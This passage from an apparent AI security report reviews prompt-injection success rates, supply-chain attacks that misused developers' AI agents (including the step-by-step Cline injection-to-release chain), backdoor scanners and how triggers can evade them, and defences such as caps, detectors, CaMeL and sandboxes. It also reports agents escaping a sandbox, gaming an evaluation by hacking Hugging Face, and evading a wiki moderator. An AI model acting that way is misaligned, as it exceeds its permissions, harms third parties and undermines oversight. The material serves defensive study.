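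Comparisons between models are less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan's automated attacker was trained against Claude models, which may make other companies' models look safer than they are. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark in which 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, concludes that newer or more capable models are not consistently more robust. Its OpenAI results only partly support this. GPT-5 was compromised more often than the smaller GPT-5 Nano (26.3% against 8.4%), but the newer GPT-5.4 was compromised less often than GPT-5 (12.6%).

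Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who can reach many agents with little effort. *AgentCanary* (2026) argues that the main danger of indirect injection is its persistence and scale, more than the success of any single attempt. A hostile page that reaches 10,000 agents and works on 0.1% of them hijacks ten.

Training has made attacks harder, but nobody has shown that it can stop a determined attacker every time. That is enough reason for operators to limit what an agent can do if an injection succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues, whose employer trains the most resistant model in their test, also conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone.

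## Which combined attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have carried out multi-stage attacks on the software that AI developers use, and in at least one case they tried to use the victims' own AI agents in the attack. The best-documented attacks depended mainly on stolen credentials. None is known to have involved poisoned training data.

Researchers' demonstrations on live products show that an attack works on software people use. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool could make an assistant send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger, by changing how the assistant used another tool that the user had already approved (SmarterArticles, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July 2026. But researchers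 choose the target and the conditions, so a demonstration can't establish that anyone has attacked a real victim this way.

A confirmed criminal or state attack shows that attackers have used the method outside the laboratory. It is often weaker evidence of how the attack worked, because the victim has to reconstruct the steps from the remaining records. Incidents with no outside attacker show how much an agent can do with its access, but they don't show that an outsider could have caused them.

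Some widely reported cases involve attackers using AI rather than attacking it. Muncaster (2026) reports in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* that Spain's data protection agency has recorded the country's first AI-powered data breach. The attacker used the agent as a tool, so the case provides little information about how to attack an AI system.

### Nx: stolen credentials and the victims' own AI tools

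Nx is a set of programming tools that developers install about six million times a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, where they stayed for four hours. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an automated workflow on GitHub, where the team keeps its code. The workflow ran commands that the attackers had hidden in the title of a proposed code change. The attackers used this flaw to steal the credential that authorises new releases, and deleted some of the traces.

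The malicious packages collected passwords and other secrets from developers' computers and posted them publicly on GitHub. They also tried to use AI coding tools installed on the computers to search for more sensitive files. This second step is agent misuse, because the attackers used permissions that developers had given to their own agents. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that the malware also tried to shut down a victim's computer whenever the user opened a new command window.

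The AI step looks rather ineffective in figures from Wiz, which sells cloud security products and so benefits when companies worry about such attacks. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools the malware looked for. Some tools were badly configured, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. In many other cases, the search covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The AI step stole data in less than a quarter of cases, and the more than 20,000 files it took contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. If the two figures cover the same victims, the AI step supplied less than 5% of the secrets.

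The attackers then used leaked GitHub credentials to make public more than 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts. They had time because victims were slow to cancel the credentials. Wiz found that almost 90% still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the leaked files.

### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

The compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, is the best public example of an attack that may have started with a prompt injection and ended by installing software on other people's computers. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands.

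The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could exploit this, and Cline's *Post-mortem* confirms the sequence:

1. A hostile instruction in a report's title leads the agent to run the attacker's code.
2. That code overfills a store of temporary files that the agent's workflow shares with the one that builds nightly releases. GitHub deletes the legitimate files to make room, and the attacker replaces them with altered ones.
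3. The nightly workflow loads the altered files, which gives the attacker its publishing credentials.
4. The attacker publishes a release in Cline's name.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, tried several times to reach the company, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours. The damage was small because the only change was to install OpenClaw, the open-source agent, but the same access could have delivered a credential stealer.

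The evidence is stronger for some of the four steps than for others. The unauthorised release is certain. Khan also found failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that look like the result of altered files, and on February 10 he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold valid Cline credentials. The first step is inferred. Khan calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline describes what an attacker could have done with the agent but does not identify an actual hostile report.

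### LiteLLM, Mini Shai-Hulud and Microsoft's Agent Framework

Attackers later targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to AI models from different companies. On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and remained available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code to steal cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. The attack did not affect customers who used the company's official packaged version, which installs only fixed, known versions of its components. In a later update, LiteLLM reported no signs of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

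LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran in its own automated checks. Trivy had suffered a break-in a few weeks earlier. StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated software workflows, reports that a GitHub account describing itself as an autonomous AI agent targeted at least seven code repositories between February 21 and March 2 and took full control of Trivy's. Neither LiteLLM nor StepSecurity shows that this break-in supplied the credentials used against LiteLLM, so the two events may not have been part of the same attack.

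The largest later case is Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that a group called TeamPCP released on May 11, 2026. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026), written for the security vendor Expel, counts more than 170 compromised packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The worm took over projects' release workflows to obtain valid publishing credentials, then stole secrets from the computers it reached.

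The worm also wrote itself into the settings of the coding agent Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. VentureBeat reports that it therefore ran again each time a developer opened a project, even if the developer had removed the infected package. This resembles the persistence stage of the promptware kill chain, except that the attackers didn't need to manipulate a model, because the settings file runs code directly. The worm also left a warning that it would wipe the owner's computer if anyone cancelled a particular credential, and VentureBeat says the threat was real. This can discourage victims from cancelling credentials, which would have limited the damage at Nx.

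Grafana Labs, a software company, was among the organisations hit through TanStack, one of the infected projects. On May 17 its staff worked out how the attackers had got in, and by that night they had shut them out by replacing or suspending the exposed credentials. They still froze all non-critical code changes the next morning, which disrupted ordinary work. They began to lift the freeze eight days later, on May 26, after reviewing the code for tampering.

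On November 17, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). The malicious code ran whenever an affected computer started Python, even if nobody was using the framework. It could also request new credentials from Microsoft's cloud, so replacing the stored ones would not have been enough. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers gained publishing access.

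### Agents that acted without an outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) describes a less technical episode in which OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and worked around its moderator.

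No adversary directed the agents, so these were control incidents as NIST and its partner agencies use the term. They still show that agents can complete long intrusions in which one step prepares the next. An attacker who managed to redirect such an agent would probably not be limited by its skill, but the incidents don't show how easy it would be to redirect.

It can be hard for a victim to tell a deliberate attack from an accident. WorkOS, which makes software for developers, noticed on October 30 that something had copied customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A researcher later came forward to say that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and copied the records by accident, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The agent used ARTEX, a security testing framework that intruders have also used in deliberate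 attacks. The company's records of the incident would look much the same in either case, and its conclusion that nobody meant harm rests largely on the researcher's word.

### What decoy servers and security vendors detect

Published incidents are a small and unusual sample of attacks, so researchers also set up honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever contacts them. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Over 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

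| Type of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which models or software version the server has | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Using a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Adding, changing or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of this was automated probing. More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic questions, probably sent to check that a model was answering. A few persistent visitors also accounted for much of the traffic. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, about 22% of the total.

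Elzer and colleagues also recorded visitors' attempts to read stored passwords, install cryptocurrency-mining software and exhaust the server's resources. In 29 requests, visitors tried to create a model under the name of an existing official one, either to test what the server would allow or to deceive its users. On a real server, an attempt to deceive users this way would tamper with a deployed model without changing any training data.

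One visitor from a Russian internet provider tried many of these methods in a single campaign. The requests were mostly separate attempts to find a weakness rather than stages of a combined attack, and a failure in one did not affect the others. The decoys had no model behind them and gave only simple replies, so an attacker could not get far enough to use one success to set up another.

Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but their decoys didn't read web pages or emails. The decoys also couldn't detect poisoned training data.

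SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by Check Point, which sells security products, in which detections of indirect injections in customers' traffic rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. If the share rose from roughly 0.2% to 1%, a constant rate of false alarms could explain at most a fifth of the May figure. Most of the rise would therefore be real, unless Check Point changed its detector or its customers started sending a different kind of traffic. Both are plausible while companies are adding agents quickly. Detections are also only attempts, and some may be customers' own security tests.

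Other reports suggest that interest in indirect prompt injection is probably growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for it. Legitimate companies have used the technique too. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data from the computers they ran on. The company had treated these prompts as a measure against abuse of its services.

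### Has anyone joined all three kinds of attack?

None of these cases combines corrupted training data, runtime disruption of an AI system and agent misuse. Matsuoka's review likewise found no public case of the related sequence from a dormant implant to widespread destruction. The documented attacks have partial equivalents:

| Case | What the attackers corrupted | Disruption | Agent misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
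| Nx | Software packages | Attempted shutdown of victims' computers | Searching files with victims' AI tools |
| Cline | Temporary build files and one release | None reported | Probable, through the bug-report agent |
| LiteLLM | Software packages | None reported | None reported |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Software packages and agent settings | Threat to wipe a computer | Code that runs when a coding agent starts |
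| Microsoft's Agent Framework | Software packages | None reported | None reported |

Nx comes closest to the full sequence, with an entry in every column. But the attackers corrupted software instead of training data, and they aimed the shutdowns at developers' computers, not at an AI service. The shutdowns also did not prepare a later step, and may have alerted victims.

An attack that combined all three stages could happen without becoming public. When a backdoored model does something harmful, perhaps months after the poisoning, the operator may mistake this for an ordinary model error. One company may hold the training records, another the logs of the runtime disruption and a third the record of what the agent did, and none has an obvious reason to share its records. A victim that did discover the attack might prefer not to disclose it.

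The lack of a public case is poor evidence that nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but fairly good evidence that these attacks aren't common. As a rough illustration, suppose victims discover each of the three steps half the time, independently, and publish half of the attacks they fully uncover. One attack in 16 would then become public. If there had been five such attacks, the chance that none had become public would be (15/16)⁵, or about 72%. With 50 attacks, it would be about 4%.

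Another, simpler explanation is that poisoning a model takes access, patience and some luck in later training, while anyone who can publish a release in a project's name can reach its users' computers directly.

### Do ordinary weaknesses matter more than attacks on the model?

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, calls the risks to AI infrastructure "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". An unprotected model server lets strangers use expensive hardware for free, and a badly configured one can expose the keys to a company's other AI services. The laboratory makes a scanner that looks for such weaknesses, so it has an interest in emphasizing them, but plenty of independent evidence supports its argument. For example, Elzer and colleagues cite a study that found 152,137 exposed Ollama addresses over about a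 year.

The incidents also support the argument, because in every case in the table attackers gained the ability to publish software in someone else's name, and most of the harm followed from that. AI companies are exposed in the same way. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes how researchers' AI agents reportedly entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours in October 2026, through a supplier's software rather than one of Anthropic's models.

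This pattern may exist partly because investigators have good tools for tracing a stolen credential but hardly any for tracing a model's bad decision back to a poisoned document. It could also change. Stealing credentials is currently easy, but if companies make it harder, attacks on models will become relatively more attractive.

The stronger objection is that agents create new ways to reach ordinary weaknesses. At Nx, a workflow ran commands hidden in a title, a kind of flaw that programmers have known about for decades and know how to fix. At Cline, the title was just text, dangerous only because an agent that could run commands read it. Cline compares this to giving every GitHub user access to a command line. Without the agent, an outsider would have needed another way to reach the shared files and, through them, the publishing credentials.

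An ordinary weakness can also expose the model. Yang and colleagues at Tencent note that an intruder on an open server may be able to poison the models stored there, and visitors to the honeypots tried to create models under official names. An attacker who can replace a model doesn't need to slip documents into its training data and hope that the effect survives. For most operators, the better first step is therefore to close open servers and quickly cancel exposed credentials, even if their main worry is the model. These steps aren't enough for an operator whose agent reads messages from strangers, because Cline's agent already had the access it needed without stealing anything.

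## How are the defences at each layer tested, and how well do they work?

A fair test of a defence compares attack success rates with and without it, and also measures its drawbacks: normal tasks the system no longer completes, false alarms about harmless inputs, and added delay. If a test leaves out the drawbacks, a useless defence can look good, because a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

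Testers also need to say what counts as a successful attack. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, separate three outcomes. In model compromise, hostile content changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact is a verifiable harmful change outside the model, such as a deleted file. A sandbox may do nothing about model compromise and still prevent system impact, so a test that measures only the model's response would not show this benefit. The team examined 22 studies of attacks on agents in detail, and only seven of them tested a defence.

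A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for testing defences as models improve. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on selected existing cases, and no attack succeeded in any configuration because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them all. Those cases therefore couldn't show whether the defences worked. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. Two detectors, PromptArmor and a DeBERTa classifier, each cut this to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 40 cases, in which 7.5% would be three successful attacks, so small differences between defences mean little.

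Even tests with new attacks can overstate how well a defence works if the attacker doesn't know it is there. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Gu and colleagues describe a similar failure in defences against GateDrain, the attack that makes easy inputs look difficult so that a device sends them to an expensive cloud model. Researchers tried twelve simple ways of cleaning the input first, such as compressing the image. Once they adapted the attack to the cleaning step, at least 99.8% of the attacked inputs went to the cloud again. The designers of a related filter had expected such methods to withstand adaptive attacks.

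### Checking training data

Provenance checks establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The cryptographic hashes described earlier can detect changes to web datasets, but they can't help if the content was already hostile when the publisher collected it. Similarly, *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature can prove who published an agent's tool, but the tool's description may still be malicious. Environment poisoning is even harder to address this way, because the developer's own agent produces the poisoned records and their provenance is genuine.

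Screening inspects the content instead, and it works best on poisoned data that looks odd. In the experiments described earlier, rewriting web text removed gibberish but left most of the planted claims about companies, and guardrail models missed most of the records planted directly in agents' training data.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

If poisoned data gets through, a developer can still examine the finished model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner generates text from a suspect model without giving it a prompt. The model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples, and if they appear in this text, the scanner uses them to reconstruct the trigger.

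According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Another backdoor made models write insecure code, so its output varied more. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models with this backdoor. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

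The method works only if traces of the poison appear in the text the model generates, and they may not. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by a style of writing about a subject rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, on one model, but a scanner can't reconstruct a trigger from text the model doesn't generate.

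Other scanners look at a model's parameters or internal activity. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made in a suspect model with those in clean ones. Its first published version gave no false alarms, but all the clean models in that test had been trained with the same recipe. The scanner flagged two of six clean models that the researchers trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Rescaling the measurements fixed this. The problem matters for scanners in general, because a company that downloads a model often doesn't know how its developers trained it.

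*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that found all three backdoored models in its first test but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious". It gave the backdoored models a more serious label, but an auditor who had to follow up every flagged model would have saved no work. Two other scanners have had larger tests. *EntropyScan* (2026) examines models that process both images and text, and *TokenScanner* (2026) examines small add-ons that customise image generators.

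| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack, fixed outputs | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after rescaling | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| *EntropyScan* | 97.3% of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% | 10.95% |

False alarms matter more than the table suggests, because backdoored models are probably rare outside the laboratory. If a share q of models is backdoored, and a scanner detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

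qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

If one add-on in 1,000 has a backdoor, then at TokenScanner's rates an auditor would investigate about 113 false alarms for each backdoored file found. That may be tolerable for a site that can automate a second check, but not for a small team that inspects models by hand.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat trigger reconstruction. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes how an attacker can do this in models that detect objects in images, by training the model to respond only to one exact pattern. A scanner that reconstructs nearly the right pattern then gets no response and classifies the model as clean. The programme's contractors designed the ODSCAN scanner to address this problem and evaluated it on 594 models, 290 of them backdoored. Matsuoka warns that Microsoft's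 language-model scanner may miss triggers trained in this way.

Backdoors may be easier to catch as they activate. Matsuoka reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. They ranked a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves. Such monitors can also raise many false alarms when their calibration data doesn't match real work, as happened in Watch the Weights.

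### Training with a guarantee

Certified training limits what poisoned data can do, whatever the attacker puts in it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced the best-known method, which works by voting:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number, assigns every example to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the most common answer wins.

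Suppose there are 100 models, and 70 vote for one answer, 20 for another and 10 for various others. An example that an attacker adds or removes affects only one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up. After m such changes the count is 70 − m against 20 + m, so the leading answer stays ahead as long as

70 − m > 20 + m, or m < 25.

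The attacker therefore can't change the result with 24 additions or removals. With 25, the vote is tied at 45 each. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the guarantee extends to 25 in the half of possible class orderings where the original winner has the lower number.

Altering an existing example counts as one change if the altered version stays in the same group, and the guarantee then covers about 25 altered examples. But the hash function may send the altered version to a different group. That amounts to one removal and one addition, which can affect two models, so the guarantee then covers only 12 altered examples.

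The guarantee does not depend on the poison's content, so it holds however clever the poison is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. For handwritten digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* could guarantee at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or removals. On another image dataset, the number of additions or removals was 20.

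The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Using more groups reduces the influence of each poisoned example but also weakens each model, and weaker models agree less often, which narrows the margin of the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by reusing each example in several models in a controlled way. There may not be much more to gain, since the *Lethal Dose Conjecture*, if true, implies that voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the approach also assumes poisoned examples are few compared with the size of the dataset.

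Useful voting guarantees look hard to achieve for language models. Even when all k models agree, the guarantee covers only fewer than k/2 changes. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 documents, so guaranteeing against that many would take more than 500 separate models. Each would learn from less than 0.2% of the text, and the operator would have to run all of them to answer one question. Good answers to the same question also seldom match word for word, so the models would probably have to vote on one token at a time, and the guarantee would have to hold for every token.

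The guarantee pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to control a model. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough. Splitting the data would therefore probably protect a language model against more poison than the guarantee covers, but that extra protection would be an experimental result, not a certified one. Certified training is more practical for a small classifier, such as a spam filter, that a company trains on data from the public.

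### Limits on a running system

Operators can limit runtime disruption with caps, which stop a request once it has used a set amount of time, tokens or money. Gu and colleagues point out that a cap works without identifying an attack, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising the input. Detectors have done badly by comparison. The ReasoningBomb attack got past three of them 98.4% to 99.8% of the time.

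A cap has to limit the computation itself. Asking a model to answer briefly doesn't do this, because the model may ignore the request. Limiting the output of a slow step doesn't reduce the work done in that step. In one test of object detectors under attack, a limit of 10 detections cut the output from 152–300 objects to 6–8. But the detectors applied the limit after comparing all their candidates, so the test doesn't show that they ran any faster.

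Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested four limits on agents that receive large tool results: the number of input tokens, the growth in input from one call to the next, the number of tool calls, and total spending. The combined limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed, at each of three settings. The checks took a few millionths of a second. The limits also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a model provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

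The recorded attacks couldn't adapt to the limits, so the researchers constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to stay under the growth limit. Other limits caught these, and none cost more than $0.105, compared with an average of $0.82 for the unprotected attack sessions described earlier. The researchers calculated these results from the rules instead of running live attacks, but the sequences are a reasonable check of how much an informed attacker could spend.

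The growth limit wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs at the middle setting, but the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed the tool-call rule to allow a long series of calls unless the input was also growing suspiciously. This removed those interruptions and still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, though the researchers had designed the new rule using the same 60 workflows. The spending limit still stopped seven of those workflows.

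A separate test of spending limits used 24 workflows. With a fixed limit of $0.10, the agent finished 13. The limit stopped nine others after the agent had completed nine of ten milestones in each, so the operator paid for nearly all the work and got no result. When the agent could spend up to $0.16 after verified progress, it finished 22. The larger budget may explain the whole improvement, because the researchers didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16.

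Few operators seem to have such protections. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools. They found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17 projects, a limit on cost in one, and all four in none. Some operators may set limits elsewhere in their systems, which this search would miss.

Rate limits work well against one heavy user but poorly against an attacker with many identities. Gu and colleagues tested this using GateDrain. Limiting each source and reserving capacity for logged-in users isolated those users from the attack but didn't bound the total load from anonymous requests, so the researchers added an overall limit. The 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users then fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the share of legitimate anonymous requests that the system rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%.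 Rejected requests fell back to the smaller model on the device, and overall accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 85.5%. The overall limit is a good choice only if the small model's answers are acceptable and anonymous users don't depend on the cloud.

TrackShield protects the object tracking in a vehicle's camera system against SlowTrack, the attack that led to simulated crashes. Its cap limits how many objects enter each matching step, and its anomaly detector removes objects that are probably false when their number rises abnormally. Together they cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds, and the share of missed 50-millisecond deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. The defence added about one millisecond per frame. The anomaly detector's threshold matters because the most aggressive setting reduced a standard accuracy score on normal video from 57.19 to 14.70.

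TrackShield protects only the matching steps. With a different tracker, tracking took 10.94 seconds under attack, and about 10.85 of those seconds went to an earlier step that TrackShield's cap did not affect. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit an attack across a whole system, or to withstand a latency attack adapted to it.

### Detectors and rules for agents

Most published tests of agent defences use injections that try to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the task the agent already has. In one case, an agent must settle a buyer's claim about a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99 as the correct total. If the attack succeeds, the agent still settles the claim but refunds $175 too much.

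The researchers wrote 90 such cases and ran them on five models with seven defences. Each result in the table is an average over the models.

| Defence | Method | Attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | Detects and removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
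| DRIFT, full | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | Checks that the evidence supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a generated policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

DRIFT's isolator, an injection detector, gives the best balance in this test, but it does worse than its average against false claims. When the hostile text directly stated the attacker's goal, as in older benchmarks, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time. When the text made a false claim about the current state of affairs, they succeeded 12.1% of the time, about five times as often. A detector that looks for suspicious instructions can easily miss a false claim written as an ordinary statement about a refund. A benchmark limited to direct instructions would therefore have missed this weakness.

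Rules about tool use did little, because the attacks used the tools that the task required. On the two models that the researchers examined closely, the full version of DRIFT and Progent blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls and interrupted legitimate work much more often.

The attackers in this study were only partly adaptive. The researchers rewrote some attacks for up to three rounds to evade a separate detector, and the same weaknesses remained. They did not optimise any attacks against the defences themselves. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, are older than the current leading ones.

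Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over any that arrive in a document. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign, the same rate as against the undefended model. SecAlign came with its own model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. The earlier backdoor experiments showed that poisoned training data can also disable this kind of defence.

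The 2026 results for Claude models described earlier include only attack success rates, measured over different numbers of attempts. They therefore can't show whether newer models would do better than DRIFT's isolator with the same loss of completed tasks.

An agent can also ask the user to confirm an action before taking it. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept requesting clarification before it acted, which was incompatible with a benchmark that expected immediate action. The paper suggests that training models to confirm sensitive operations may be an effective defence. Confirmations would take up the user's time, and a user who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

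### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

A stronger approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. In CaMeL, the best-known design of this type, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't call tools or change the plan. The surrounding software records where each value came from and checks this record against security policies before every tool call.

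Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice in their inbox. The program might find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A hostile email can't add a step that forwards the user's other messages, because the program has no such step. The email could still supply a false account number, so CaMeL also needs a policy, such as requiring account numbers to come from the company's own supplier list. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues note that systems like this enforce rules about where information comes from but can't establish that it is true.

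CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in both recent comparisons, with 1.3% on the task-tampering cases and 2.5% on the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*. However, the agent completed only 13.3% and 27.5% of its tasks in those tests, respectively. Some of the security probably comes from these incomplete tasks, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to do harm.

These results are much worse than earlier ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, an established benchmark, CaMeL was far more secure than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. The difference probably comes from the kind of task. An agent that settles disputes has to find out what happened before it can decide what to do, and it takes important values such as refund amounts from what it reads, so a plan written in advance suits this work badly. Zhang,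 Bertran and colleagues also wrote the policies for CaMeL themselves, and more permissive ones might have let the agent finish more tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the design's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also extends the design to systems of several agents, where an injection in one agent's database could otherwise spread to another agent through messages. *Learning to Inject*, however, argues that such designs "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". Both could be right about different jobs. A fixed plan is little hindrance when paying invoices from known suppliers, because the steps are the same every time, but investigating a complaint can't follow one.

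### Sandboxes and monitors of action sequences

A sandbox restricts the files, networks and credentials that an agent can reach. As Truong-Le and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop hostile text from influencing the agent, so tests should measure how much damage a hijacked agent can still do. That depends on each operator's settings, so a general success rate is almost meaningless. An attack that is harmless in a restricted test environment may do serious damage in a company that grants broader access. Testers should also try to break out of the sandbox, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another.

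A sandbox can't stop harm that consists entirely of permitted actions. Monitors that check the whole sequence of actions are meant to catch such harm. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes one for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The monitor would sit between the agent and its tools and read every call and response.

ChainWatch would describe each call with 20 numbers, covering for instance whether the call reads or sends data and how sensitive its contents are. A hidden Markov model would then assign the call to one of six attack stages, from reconnaissance to stealing data. Such a model treats the stages as hidden states that have to be inferred from the calls. For stages s₁, s₂, … and calls v₁, v₂, …, it scores each possible sequence of stages as

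π(s₁) B(s₁, v₁) × A(s₁, s₂) B(s₂, v₂) × …,

where π gives the probability of starting in a stage, A the probability of moving from one stage to another, and B how likely a call like v is at stage s. The sequence with the highest score is the best explanation of what the agent is doing. Five rules would then look for suspicious progress over the last ten calls.

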